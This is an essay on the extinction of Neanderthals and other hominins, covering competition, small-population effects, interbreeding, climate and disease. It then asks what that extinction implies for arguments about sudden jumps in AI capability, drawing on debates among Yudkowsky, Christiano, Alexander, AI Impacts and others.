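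Most of the evidence concerns Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years, through several ice ages. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) places early *H. sapiens* in north-western Europe from around 47,000 years ago, so the Neanderthals vanished within about 7,000 years of *H. sapiens* arriving there. If their extinction had been equally likely at any time in those 400,000 years, the chance of it falling in those 7,000 years would be under 2%. Pure coincidence is therefore hard to believe, although a change in climate could have helped *H. sapiens* to spread while harming the Neanderthals. The two species may not have met everywhere, since radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that they never overlapped in Belgium.

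### Competition

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, compared the archaeological records of Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* and concluded that the differences were too small to support the traditional explanation that Neanderthals died out because *H. sapiens* had better weapons, a broader diet or a better mind. Their argument covers only abilities that leave archaeological traces. If *H. sapiens* had wider friendships between distant groups, for example, these could have mattered a great deal in a bad winter and left little trace.

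A small advantage could have been enough. Suppose that two species live off the same resources, that the land can feed only so many people, and that one species grows faster than the other by a fraction $s$ in each generation. If $R_0$ is the ratio of their numbers at the start, the ratio after $t$ generations is

$$R_t=R_0(1+s)^t$$

If *H. sapiens* had a 4% reproductive advantage in each 29-year generation, it would go from 1% of the total population to 99% in about 6,800 years, roughly as long as it overlapped with Neanderthals in Europe. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 27,000 years. The advantage could be more births or fewer infant deaths, and it need not have anything to do with intelligence.

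*Living on the edge* (Degioanni et al., 2019) found that Neanderthals could have been even more fragile than this. In its simulation, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children wiped out the population in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% did so in 10,000 years. Competition for food could easily have had an effect that small, but so could many other things, which makes it hard to infer the cause from the extinction itself.

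How fragile the Neanderthals were depends on how many of them there were. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) cites estimates from 5,000 to 150,000 people across their whole geographic range. In its simulations of Spain and Portugal, a dense population with a high birth rate survived unless something made it collapse suddenly. That fits the archaeological record poorly, so the real population was probably smaller or less resilient.

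### Climate, disease and violence

Cold had nearly wiped out the Neanderthals once before. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) analysed mitochondrial DNA from dozens of individuals. Before about 60,000 years ago, European Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages. But 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belong to a single lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago, during a period of severe cold. Archaeological sites from that time are concentrated in southern France. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that a small group sheltered there and its descendants later repopulated Europe.

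The Neanderthals therefore recovered from at least one climatic disaster. The same study finds a second fall in their effective population size, which began about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, shortly before they disappeared. This time they did not recover. The obvious difference is that *H. sapiens* was now in Europe, perhaps occupying land that Neanderthals would otherwise have resettled. But mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from mothers and behaves as a single gene, so it gives only a rough picture of population size.

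*H. sapiens* may also have brought diseases to which Neanderthals had no resistance. When Degioanni and colleagues simulated this as a 10% drop in infant survival, the simulated Neanderthals died out much faster than the archaeological record suggests the real ones did. Disease would also have had trouble spreading between groups that lived so far apart. Degioanni and colleagues think that an epidemic or violence could have wiped out the Neanderthals in some areas, but not across a whole continent.

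There is some evidence of violence against Neanderthals, but it does not implicate *H. sapiens*. At Goyet in Belgium, several Neanderthals were butchered and apparently eaten. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the victims whose DNA they could sequence were women or adolescent girls and young boys, none of them closely related. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that the victims came from elsewhere. The cannibals may well have been other Neanderthals.

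### Small populations

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) asked whether Neanderthals could have died out even if they had been identical to modern humans and had never competed with them. They used software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. It simulates each individual's birth, breeding and death, with outcomes determined randomly each year. They started with populations of 50 to 5,000 and ran each simulation ten times for up to 10,000 simulated years.

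Inbreeding alone did little harm. With as many harmful recessive genes as living people carry, only the populations of 50 were at risk. Even if Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, each band would have had about a one-in-ten chance of dying out, and all hundred would have had to die out for the species to disappear.

Thin populations have another problem, which biologists call the Allee effect. When people are scarce, it is harder to find a mate or get help with hunting and childcare, so fewer children are born, which makes people scarcer still. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the share of women who give birth each year as

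$$E=p_0\frac{N}{N+A}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $p_0$ is the share when people are plentiful, and $A$ is the strength of the effect. They set $p_0$ at 0.33, or one child every three years. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs once $A$ reached 301, which lowers $E$ to 0.25, or one child every four years. Birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the researchers concluded that an unremarkable drop in births might have been enough.

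This comparison doesn't show how much the result depends on population size. With $A$ at 301, a connected population of 70,000 would lose only 0.4% of its births. In the researchers' simpler model, it would die out only if the interval reached 3.84 years, which corresponds to an $A$ of about 19,000. For that to happen, a shortage of mates would have to reduce births noticeably among tens of thousands of people. The explanation is much more plausible for a few hundred or a few thousand people cut off from everyone else. Nobody has measured $A$ in humans, so the simulations show only that extinction by this route was possible.

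Some Neanderthals lived in isolated groups. Genomes from the Altai Mountains of Siberia contain long stretches in which both copies of the DNA are identical, a sign that the parents were close relatives. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) reports bone abnormalities in one group and presents them as support for the idea that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

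The late Neanderthals of Belgium and France look different. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues collected genetic data from 27 of them, including a nearly complete genome from a woman or girl who lived about 45,000 years ago. Her genome had no excess of long identical stretches, and none of the better-preserved individuals were closely related to each other. Harmful mutations were not significantly more common than in earlier Neanderthals on any of three measures. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) that this population "does not seem to be dying out". These results are strong evidence against a long genetic decline, at least in this region. They are weaker evidence against a quick collapse, because the people in the sample may have lived just before it, and the comparison of harmful mutations involved few genomes.

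Early *H. sapiens* in Europe could be just as isolated. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) describes people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia and belonged to a single population of only a few hundred. In the two best genomes, long stretches where the copies from both parents were identical made up 5.2% and 7.2% of the DNA, about the same as in a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia (7.0%). This population left no living descendants either, but other *H. sapiens* lived elsewhere and could replace it, while the Neanderthals had no comparable population elsewhere.

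Vaesen and colleagues describe a model by Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman in which that reserve determines the outcome. Neither species has an advantage, and groups of both die out at random. Because more migrants leave Africa than enter it, *H. sapiens* gradually fills the vacant places until no Neanderthals remain. Vaesen and colleagues add that *H. sapiens* could have harmed Neanderthals simply by settling between their groups and cutting them off from one another. This would explain why Neanderthals, who had been scarce for so long, disappeared when they did. *H. sapiens* would then have played a real part in their extinction, but we could infer little from that about which species was cleverer.

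### Absorption by interbreeding

Neanderthals might instead have merged into a larger population. They certainly interbred with modern humans. Each generation cuts inherited segments of DNA into shorter pieces, so the length of the Neanderthal segments in an ancient genome shows roughly how long before that person's lifetime the mixing happened. Sümer and colleagues calculated that the Ranis and Zlatý kůň people lived 56 to 98 generations after the mixing, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding the radiocarbon age of one of the Ranis bones dates the mixing to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) used more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and found a single extended period of mixing, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago.

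Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how far such mixing could go. In their model, *H. sapiens* migrants repeatedly join Neanderthal groups and make up a fraction $\chi$ of the group each time. After $J$ rounds, the Neanderthal share of the group's genes is

$$(1-\chi)^J$$

If migrants made up 2% of a group every 50 years, the Neanderthal share would fall to 0.5% in about 13,000 years, even if neither species had any advantage. Amadei and colleagues conclude that near-total replacement could have taken 10,000 to 30,000 years, which is rather long compared with the time the two species overlapped in Europe.

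The genomes of late Neanderthals are a more serious problem for this model. At 2% every 50 years, more than half of a group's DNA would come from *H. sapiens* within 2,000 years. Yet none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA has any recent *H. sapiens* ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues searched ten of the genomes for *H. sapiens* segments. Recent mixing should have left several longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, but the longest candidate measured 0.41 centimorgans. Amadei and colleagues reply that people still recognisable as Neanderthals at that date would have come from the few groups that had escaped mixing. That is possible, but researchers have not found any of the heavily mixed groups that the model predicts.

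By contrast, all 13 *H. sapiens* genomes from Europe and Asia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. One possible reason for the imbalance is that the children of mixed couples usually grew up among *H. sapiens*. In that case, Neanderthal groups would have lost potential parents without gaining any *H. sapiens* DNA. This kind of absorption fits the genomes better than Amadei's, and it could have badly hurt small groups.

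Interbreeding probably does not explain the disappearance of most Neanderthals. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004) calculated that free interbreeding would have left living people with a very large share of Neanderthal DNA. The two groups did interbreed, contrary to the title, but the calculation is still useful because the actual share is small. Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) puts it at 1–2% in people outside Africa. Natural selection removed some Neanderthal DNA soon after the mixing, so the original share was higher, but nothing suggests it was anywhere near half.

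The loss of the Neanderthals was therefore not complete. Some of their genes became common in living people, including genes that affect immunity, skin colour and metabolism. Denisovan DNA also survives, especially in Oceania. Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* exchanged genes on and off for a very long time, and some much earlier exchanges moved genes the other way, into Neanderthals. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates one such exchange, from a group related to early *H. sapiens*, to about 200,000 years ago. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* (2026) cites estimates that Neanderthals got about 5% of their ancestry this way.

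### The other extinct species

For other hominins, researchers can do little more than look for patterns in the dates. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) asked whether hominin species appeared and died out at different rates when many others were alive. If species compete for a limited number of ways to live, having more species alive at once should make new species rarer and extinctions more common.

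They compiled 385 fossil finds and estimated when each species began and ended. The first and last known fossils of a species usually miss the start and end of its existence, so most of their models extended its span to allow for missing fossils. They then let the extinction rate $\mu$ depend on the number of hominin species alive, $D$:

$$\mu(t)=\mu_0e^{gD(t)}$$

A positive $g$ means that crowding increases extinction. They fitted a similar equation for the appearance of new species.

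Across all hominins, new species probably appeared less often when there were already many, as in other vertebrates. Extinction had no clear link with the number of species, either overall or in *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, which is consistent with a climate explanation. In the genus *Homo*, new species apparently appeared more often when there were many hominin species, and extinctions were more common when there were few, which is the reverse of what theory predicts. In the models that allowed for missing fossils, the probability that $g$ was negative for *Homo* was over 99%. Van Holstein and Foley know of no other group with this pattern of extinction.

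One explanation the researchers propose is that, more than once, a single innovative species replaced several others at about the same time. *H. erectus* could have replaced early *Homo*, and *H. sapiens* could have replaced the species that were left. Extinctions close together would produce a negative $g$, because each one leaves fewer species alive when the next occurs. But a change in climate could also kill several species close together, and the researchers did not test whether climate or competition better explains the extinctions.

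The result is also less certain than the 99% figure suggests. The models include seven species of *Homo*, so they depend on six extinctions. In the models, four of the six happen in the last 100,000 years, and the Neanderthals die out about 10,000 years ago or later, some 30,000 years after the last good evidence of them. The allowance for missing fossils has evidently made some extinctions too late and too close together. When van Holstein and Foley used the published fossil dates instead, the probability of a negative $g$ fell to 77%.

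*Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (2024) also finds hominins unusual. In most mammal groups, old species are no more likely to die out than young ones, but older hominin species seem to have been at greater risk. Competition might explain this, but so might a tendency to divide hominin fossils into too many species, since the pattern weakens under a more conservative classification.

Hardly anything is known about the extinction of *H. erectus*. Its last known fossils, from Ngandong on Java, are about 110,000 years old, and there is no secure evidence of *H. sapiens* on the island until tens of thousands of years later. Either *H. erectus* died out without our involvement, or it survived longer but left no bones that anyone has found. Van Holstein and Foley list a last fossil date of 30,000 years ago, based on a previous dating of Ngandong, and use models to estimate that the species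 went extinct within the last 10,000 years or so. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the two species ever met on Java.

The timing is more suggestive of a role for *H. sapiens* in the disappearance of *H. floresiensis*. The last traces of *H. floresiensis* are about 50,000 years old, and *H. sapiens* had reached South-East Asia and Oceania by about 47,000 years ago. But all the evidence for its disappearance comes from a single cave, with no sign that the two species were there together. A small island population could also have died out from drought or chance.

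The DNA of living people is better evidence than fossils for how late Denisovans survived. Every population with Denisovan DNA also has DNA from the main mixing with Neanderthals. Sümer and colleagues infer that the mixing with Denisovans came later, so some Denisovans must still have been alive less than 49,000 years ago.

### Why chimpanzees survived

Darwin had a general explanation for why the species closest to us would be the ones that disappeared. In the *Origin*, he argued that the most similar forms compete hardest because they need the same food and places to live. When one form improves, it takes most from its closest relatives and tends to exterminate them first. More distant relatives can survive because they live differently.

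The survival of chimpanzees fits the idea that *H. sapiens* most threatened the species that competed with it for the same food and land. Chimpanzees live mainly on fruit in tropical forests, while humans of the last Ice Age hunted large animals and lived in many habitats. Neanderthals hunted much the same animals as *H. sapiens* in much the same places. Human hunters were therefore less of a threat to chimpanzees than to Neanderthals, even though chimpanzees would have been far less able to compete with them. Now that people want the forest for timber and farmland, chimpanzees are declining too.

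But Darwin's mechanism can't explain the whole gap. *Australopithecus*, *Paranthropus* and early *Homo*, with brains of about 400 to 800 ml, disappeared long before *H. sapiens* existed. If a better competitor drove them extinct, it was most likely *H. erectus*, yet *H. erectus* lived alongside *Paranthropus* for hundreds of thousands of years. The two may have avoided competition by eating different food, which would support Darwin's reasoning but leave the extinction of *Paranthropus* unexplained.

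### What displacement would imply

If *H. sapiens* displaced its nearest relatives, the gap between apes and humans is weaker evidence for an abrupt change in ability. A species only slightly better at the same way of life could eventually have replaced the others, leaving a wide gap between the survivors. The extinctions would also have shared a cause, so the lack of living intermediates can prove much less. But displacement doesn't rule out an abrupt change, because a species with an enormous advantage would also have displaced its rivals.

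The same history suggests that a modest advantage can end in total replacement. In the example of the two competing species, a 4% difference in growth was enough to leave one of them with 1% of the population. Even gradual growth in abilities is therefore a reason for worry, including in AI, where newer models also displace older ones.

This inference depends on competition having caused the replacement. *H. sapiens* may have had no advantage in ability if Vaesen and colleagues are right that Neanderthals' small numbers were enough to cause their extinction, or if Neanderthals merged into a larger population. The replacement could then reflect population size and isolation rather than intelligence. The genetic evidence from Belgium and France counts against a slow decline from inbreeding, and the late Neanderthal genomes count against large-scale merging. Neither result rules out the most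 likely explanation, a combination in which the more numerous *H. sapiens* took land and mates from scattered Neanderthal groups that could not replace their losses. Whether *H. sapiens* was cleverer, and by how much, remains an open question.

*H. sapiens* did not always outlast the Neanderthals. Groups of our species reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, and possibly more than 200,000. Amadei and colleagues note that those early lineages are now thought to have died out, while Neanderthals lived on in the region. Whatever advantage *H. sapiens* eventually had was either missing at that time or too small to save a few groups far from home.

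## What arguments for a sudden jump in AI lose and keep

Forecasters use the ape–human gap to support at least four arguments about AI, and the extinction of the species in between weakens some of them more than others. One way to compare the arguments is to imagine that *H. erectus*, the Neanderthals and the other intermediate species were still alive, and ask what support each argument would lose.

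| Argument | Claim about human evolution | Effect of living intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Ability leapt from the level of apes to that of humans | Would remove most of the evidence |
| Threshold | Ability grew smoothly but passed a point beyond which results changed enormously | Might show where the point lay |
| Speed | The human line changed very quickly by evolutionary standards | None on the time it took |
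| Hardware | A modestly larger brain produced vastly greater power | Would show how much size explains |

All four arguments concern takeoff, the transition from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. People who expect a sudden takeoff often combine them, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Ability in one step

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises a debate between two AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff, while Paul Christiano thinks a gradual one is more likely but gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. As Alexander summarises Yudkowsky's case, evolution spent hundreds of millions of years making animals a little cleverer, and then the transition from chimpanzee to human suddenly brought tools, language, abstract thought, mathematics, guns and spaceships.

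That list combines things that appeared at very different times. Chimpanzees already use simple tools. Hominins were flaking stone more than 3 million years ago, and written mathematics is about 5,000 years old. Stone tools and mathematics look like the result of a single leap only if we compare chimpanzees with modern humans and leave out the extinct species between them, such as *H. erectus*, which made hand axes.

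For brain size, we can measure how much the argument loses. AI Impacts, a group that looks for clues about AI in the history of technology, uses the term "discontinuity" for an advance far above what the previous trend would predict. Its paper *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same advance would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Applying this method to the step from chimpanzee to human requires extinct species, because the two living species alone provide no earlier trend. The widest gap between neighbouring averages in brain volume is 268 ml, and excluding it, brains still grew by about 260 ml per million years over the past 3 million years. Even if hominins crossed that gap in a single leap, it was worth about one million years of growth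 at that rate.

A leap in mental ability is harder to rule out. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023), a study of living and extinct primates, offers some support for uneven progress. It found that general cognitive ability evolved in bursts, with the largest increase after the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans separated from those of gorillas about 10 million years ago. But nobody can test extinct primates, so their scores have to be inferred. Part of that period also came before the chimpanzee and human lines split.

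Peñaherrera-Aguirre also found that primate species with higher cognitive ability tended to die out sooner, perhaps because large-brained animals breed slowly. If that was true of hominins, the cleverest intermediates were the least likely to survive, and their absence is even weaker evidence of a leap. However, Du and colleagues found that smaller-brained hominin species died out sooner.

The one-step argument could still be right about some particular ability. If Neanderthals were alive and their children could not learn grammar even in human families, that would be good evidence for a late and important change in the human line. But the gap between living chimpanzees and living humans is not evidence of such a change.

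### Who has made the objection

Darwin, Dawkins and Suddendorf developed the point about extinction, but they applied it to classification, ethics and psychology rather than to AI. AI Impacts, Christiano and the writer Magnus Vinding criticise using the comparison between chimpanzees and humans to predict AI, but for other reasons.

Alexander comes close to the objection that the gap looks sharp because the intermediate species died out, but he does not make it. He points out that about seven million years of intermediate steps lay between chimpanzees and humans, and he uses that figure to work out how fast a comparable change in AI would be. He also says that *H. erectus* probably had language (which is disputed) but not mathematics, and that it spread over most of the Old World but was less dominant than modern humans.

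### The argument from a single intelligent species

The extinction of other hominins weakens one argument in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says that if each improvement in hominin intelligence had been harder to evolve than the last, the leading species should have slowed down and others should mostly have caught up, so it would be very surprising to find just one species dominating. He compares intelligence with poison, which millions of species have without any getting far enough ahead to take over. He adds that while hominins were slowly evolving grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simpler language without it.

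Extinction makes the number of intelligent species alive today misleading. A hundred thousand years ago, *H. sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals and Denisovans, whose brains were about as large as ours. If they were still alive, the world would look much more like the one Yudkowsky says diminishing returns would produce, with a leader and several close competitors. If *H. sapiens* displaced them, even a small lead could have been enough to leave only one species.

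This correction has limits because Neanderthals and Denisovans inherited much of their ability from a fairly recent ancestor they shared with us, so they did not have to catch up from far behind. The point about chimpanzees also still holds, since they are alive today and have no language. That may only mean that language was never very useful to them, which is a different explanation from its being easy for hominins to evolve.

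### A threshold on a smooth path

The argument made by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares does not depend on a leap in ability. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the changes "weren't sudden, in our lineage". Our ancestors' brains kept getting slightly bigger and slightly better. They argue that this smooth growth still carried hominins over at least one threshold, and that AI could cross one in the same way.

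Their comparison is with nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next round, then $N_0$ neutrons become, after $n$ rounds,

$$N_n=N_0k^n$$

A million neutrons dwindle to about 43 in 1,000 rounds if $k$ is 0.99, but multiply to about 21 billion if $k$ is 1.01. The two piles of uranium are almost identical, and adding a little uranium to the first raises $k$ smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01.

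Intermediate skulls are what we would expect if this argument is right, so they don't count against it. Supporting it requires evidence that results rose far more sharply than ability did, and comparing chimpanzees with modern humans shows only the start and end of that rise. If *H. erectus* were still alive, farmed a little and had a rudimentary science, the rise in results would look much less sharp.

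The archaeological record suggests that we would find nothing of the kind, since even *H. sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of its existence. The sharp rise therefore still supports the threshold argument. But the steepest part of it came after brains had stopped growing, so the threshold more likely lay in how well people preserved knowledge and built on it.

If groups can cross a threshold without any change in individual brains, many AI systems might cross one without any change in their trained parameters, by keeping and extending one another's work. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

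### Whether a living *Homo erectus* would locate the threshold

Suppose a human family adopted an *H. erectus* infant. If the child learned algebra, the necessary brain existed nearly two million years ago, and most of what came later was accumulated knowledge. If the child never mastered grammar, something essential evolved after *H. erectus* branched off. A living Neanderthal could then show whether it evolved before or after our line separated from theirs. If the threshold depended on brain volume alone, it could lie anywhere between 405 and 1,330 ml, and observing a species with about 900 ml would cut that range roughly in half.

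Archaeology already provides a crude version of this test. The number of toolmaking steps rose after 600,000 years ago, which may mark a threshold, but the tools can't show whether the cause was a better brain, larger groups or better teaching. With a living population, researchers could teach some groups and not others, or bring small groups together, and see whether their technology began to accumulate.

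A living *H. erectus* would be an imperfect substitute for the ancient one. It would have evolved for two million years since its species first appeared, and it might have copied techniques from its human neighbours. Adoption experiments would avoid the second problem but not the first.

Even an exact answer for hominins might be of little use in forecasting AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several abilities may each have had to become good enough before the combination could put people on the Moon. An AI system may be far ahead of any hominin in one of these abilities and behind in another, such as long-term memory, so it has no single place on the hominin scale. They conclude that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold.

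They also doubt that early stages give much warning. They imagine someone who watches early hominins make fire, yawns, and asks to be woken when the hominins are halfway to the Moon. The joke depends on the intermediate species looking unimpressive until very late. That part fits the evidence, since an observer of the hearths at Barnham would have had no reason to expect spaceflight.

### Elapsed time

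The extinction of intermediate species does not change how long human traits took to evolve. If all those species were alive, the chimpanzee and human lines would still have separated 6 to 7 million years ago, and everything that distinguishes living humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees would still have evolved since. The difficulty with the speed argument is converting evolutionary time into engineering time.

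Alexander converts evolutionary time into AI research time by proportion. If the evolution of intelligence began 500 million years ago and AI research began at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably could not double the economy, so a takeoff that went from there to human level in a year would not count as slow.

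Alexander calls this comparison forced, and its result does depend on the starting point. The same seven million years correspond to ten years of AI research if we count from our mouse-like ancestors of about 50 million years ago, and to six weeks if we count from the origin of life about 4 billion years ago. The fossil record doesn't establish which starting point is right, but it does show that most of the growth in brain size came in the last 2 million years, or about three and a half months on Alexander's original scale. Knowing about the intermediate species therefore strengthens the case that the change was fast.

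Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument from the same record. The stretch from *Australopithecus* to *H. erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the one from *H. erectus* to us took 1.8 million. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it grew, he would expect the second stretch to take far longer than the first. He anticipates the objection that anyone can pick three convenient fossils, and replies that brain sizes, tools and campfires also seem to have advanced at a steady or rising pace.

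Average brain sizes support his claim. Brains nearly doubled from about 440 ml in a typical *Australopithecus* to 825 ml in African *H. erectus*. They nearly doubled again, to 1,500 ml in Ice Age *H. sapiens*, in a little over half the time. This argument already includes the extinct species, so it does not depend on the gap their extinction left.

But survivorship bias can enter in another way. The three species lie roughly along the line that led to us, and other lines, such as those of *Paranthropus* and *H. naledi*, did not keep pace. If their descendants were alive, the human line would look unusually fast for a hominin. The elapsed time would be the same but a poorer guide to how easily selection improves a brain. Engineering might progress at a pace closer to that of the human line, since engineers abandon designs that do not improve.

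A further difficulty is that time is a poor measure of how much work selection did. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for better brains probably intensified as hominins came to compete with one another by thinking. If so, the last two million years could contain far more improvement than their length suggests. His reply uses two standard approximations from population genetics. A new mutation that raises an individual's reproductive success by a fraction $s$ has a probability of about

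$$2s$$

of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to do so, where $N$ is the size of the population. An advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000 has only a 6% chance of spreading and needs 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. An advantage of a hundredth of that would usually disappear, and would take more than two million years to spread if it did not.

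Helpful changes to hominin brains must have continued to bring sizeable benefits, or evolution would have nearly stopped. Selection does not work toward distant goals, so each extinct stage between apes and humans had to be beneficial at the time. Yudkowsky admits that the benefits were in offspring and not necessarily in intelligence. If people preferred slightly cleverer partners, for example, a tiny improvement in thinking could have brought many extra children.

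### From *erectus*-level AI to human-level AI

Yudkowsky applies the speed argument to an imaginary case in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *H. erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach the level of *H. sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *H. erectus* and less than two million to get from there to *H. sapiens*. He describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, so engineers who had built that much should not struggle to add the rest.

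He grants that this could fail if engineers matched *H. erectus* on most tasks by methods quite unlike its brain, as they did with chess, because those methods might not extend to what only humans can do. This exception matters a great deal for today's systems, which learned from a vast quantity of human writing and never passed through a stage that resembled *H. erectus*. The last part of their development therefore has no clear counterpart in evolution from which to estimate how long it will take.

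Engineers also took a long time to cross the human range in chess. Vinding notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that more than four decades passed between the first computer victory over a human novice and the defeat of the world champion in 1997. Computing power increased about a millionfold over that period. Novices and champions belong to the same species, so no evolutionary change separates them. Chess is a narrow game, and progress on other tasks has been much faster, but the case shows that engineers can take a long time to cross a gap that is small in evolutionary terms.

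Yudkowsky corrects the speed argument for a survivorship bias among planets, not species. Intelligence might be extremely unlikely to evolve, and nobody is there to notice on the planets where it never did. He gives the example of people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed must have been lucky with every lock, so among them, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will have taken about the same time.

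By the same reasoning, very improbable steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the billions of years before intelligence appeared, and a few million years is too short for one of them. Yudkowsky concludes that evolving from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens* was probably about as easy as it looks. This correction concerns how likely hominins were to become human at all, not how many related species died out along the way.

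### Brain hardware

If the intermediate species were alive, the difference between brain volumes of 405 ml and 1,330 ml would be the same, but we could see how much the species' abilities varied with brain size. Some of these species would fit the hardware argument badly. Neanderthals, for example, had brains at least as large as those of living people, but they never farmed.

A living *H. floresiensis* would be especially informative, since its brain was close to the size of a chimpanzee's. AI Impacts argues that if evolution had aimed at human-like success, it could probably have produced human-like but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. *H. floresiensis* is about the nearest thing to a test of this claim. If its children could learn human languages, brain size would matter much less than the hardware argument assumes.

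Yudkowsky himself puts little weight on brain size. He thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in how the brain works. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. This argument is only moderately convincing. At the rate Du and colleagues calculated for selection of typical strength, a fourfold increase would take about 2.3 million years. Most of the growth in brain size took not much longer than that, so there is little delay for improvements in organisation to explain.

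Yudkowsky's stronger argument concerns why brains grew at all. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and divert the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. Hominin brains instead grew larger and used more energy. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable. Fossils show this growth, so his argument does not depend only on comparing living apes with living humans. But the small brains of *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* suggest that extra tissue was not worth the energy it used everywhere.

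Comparisons between living people also suggest that brain size played a limited role. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at 0.25 to 0.3. He estimates that doubling the brain would raise ability by about two standard deviations, a difference found between many pairs of living people. This extrapolates far beyond the normal range of brain sizes, and childhood nutrition may explain part of the correlation, but the estimate doesn't support the idea that size alone turned an ape into a human.

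Evolution has also enlarged brains by a similar factor without such dramatic results. In Alexander's summary of the debate, chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to world domination. AI models have repeatedly grown by such factors. Yudkowsky and Soares give 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That 1,200-fold increase amounts to about six triplings, each similar to the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. The models improved greatly, but no single tripling made a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

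A later one might still have that effect, and parameters are only loosely comparable to brain tissue. But AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be buying as much as they could, rather than leaving a cheap gain until the end. A sudden gain from hardware would then require another change first, such as a new algorithm that used it better.

### What evolution was favouring

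AI Impacts examines an argument it calls "hominid variation". According to this argument, humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways despite the small evolutionary distance, so evolution seems to have produced a discontinuity in returns, if not in intelligence itself. "Hominid" can include living apes as well as extinct hominins, but AI Impacts explicitly considers earlier hominids in its reply. It objects that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for science or engineering, and that humans may not have been disproportionately better than their predecessors at achieving that kind of success.

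This reply works whether or not the intermediates are alive, and the archaeological record gives it some support. For most of its history, *H. sapiens* was one foraging hominin among several. Neanderthals lasted about 400,000 years, longer than *H. sapiens* has existed so far. A biologist who counted surviving offspring 100,000 years ago might have found no discontinuity.

Christiano's explanation, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is similar. Chimpanzees gain little from technology, science or accumulated culture, so selection hardly favours the abilities behind them. Small changes that selection never favoured might therefore make chimpanzees much better at all three. Once selection began to favour these abilities in the human line, they could improve very quickly. Alexander compares evolution before humans to a company that makes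 excellent products but has forgotten to hire anyone to sell them. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily.

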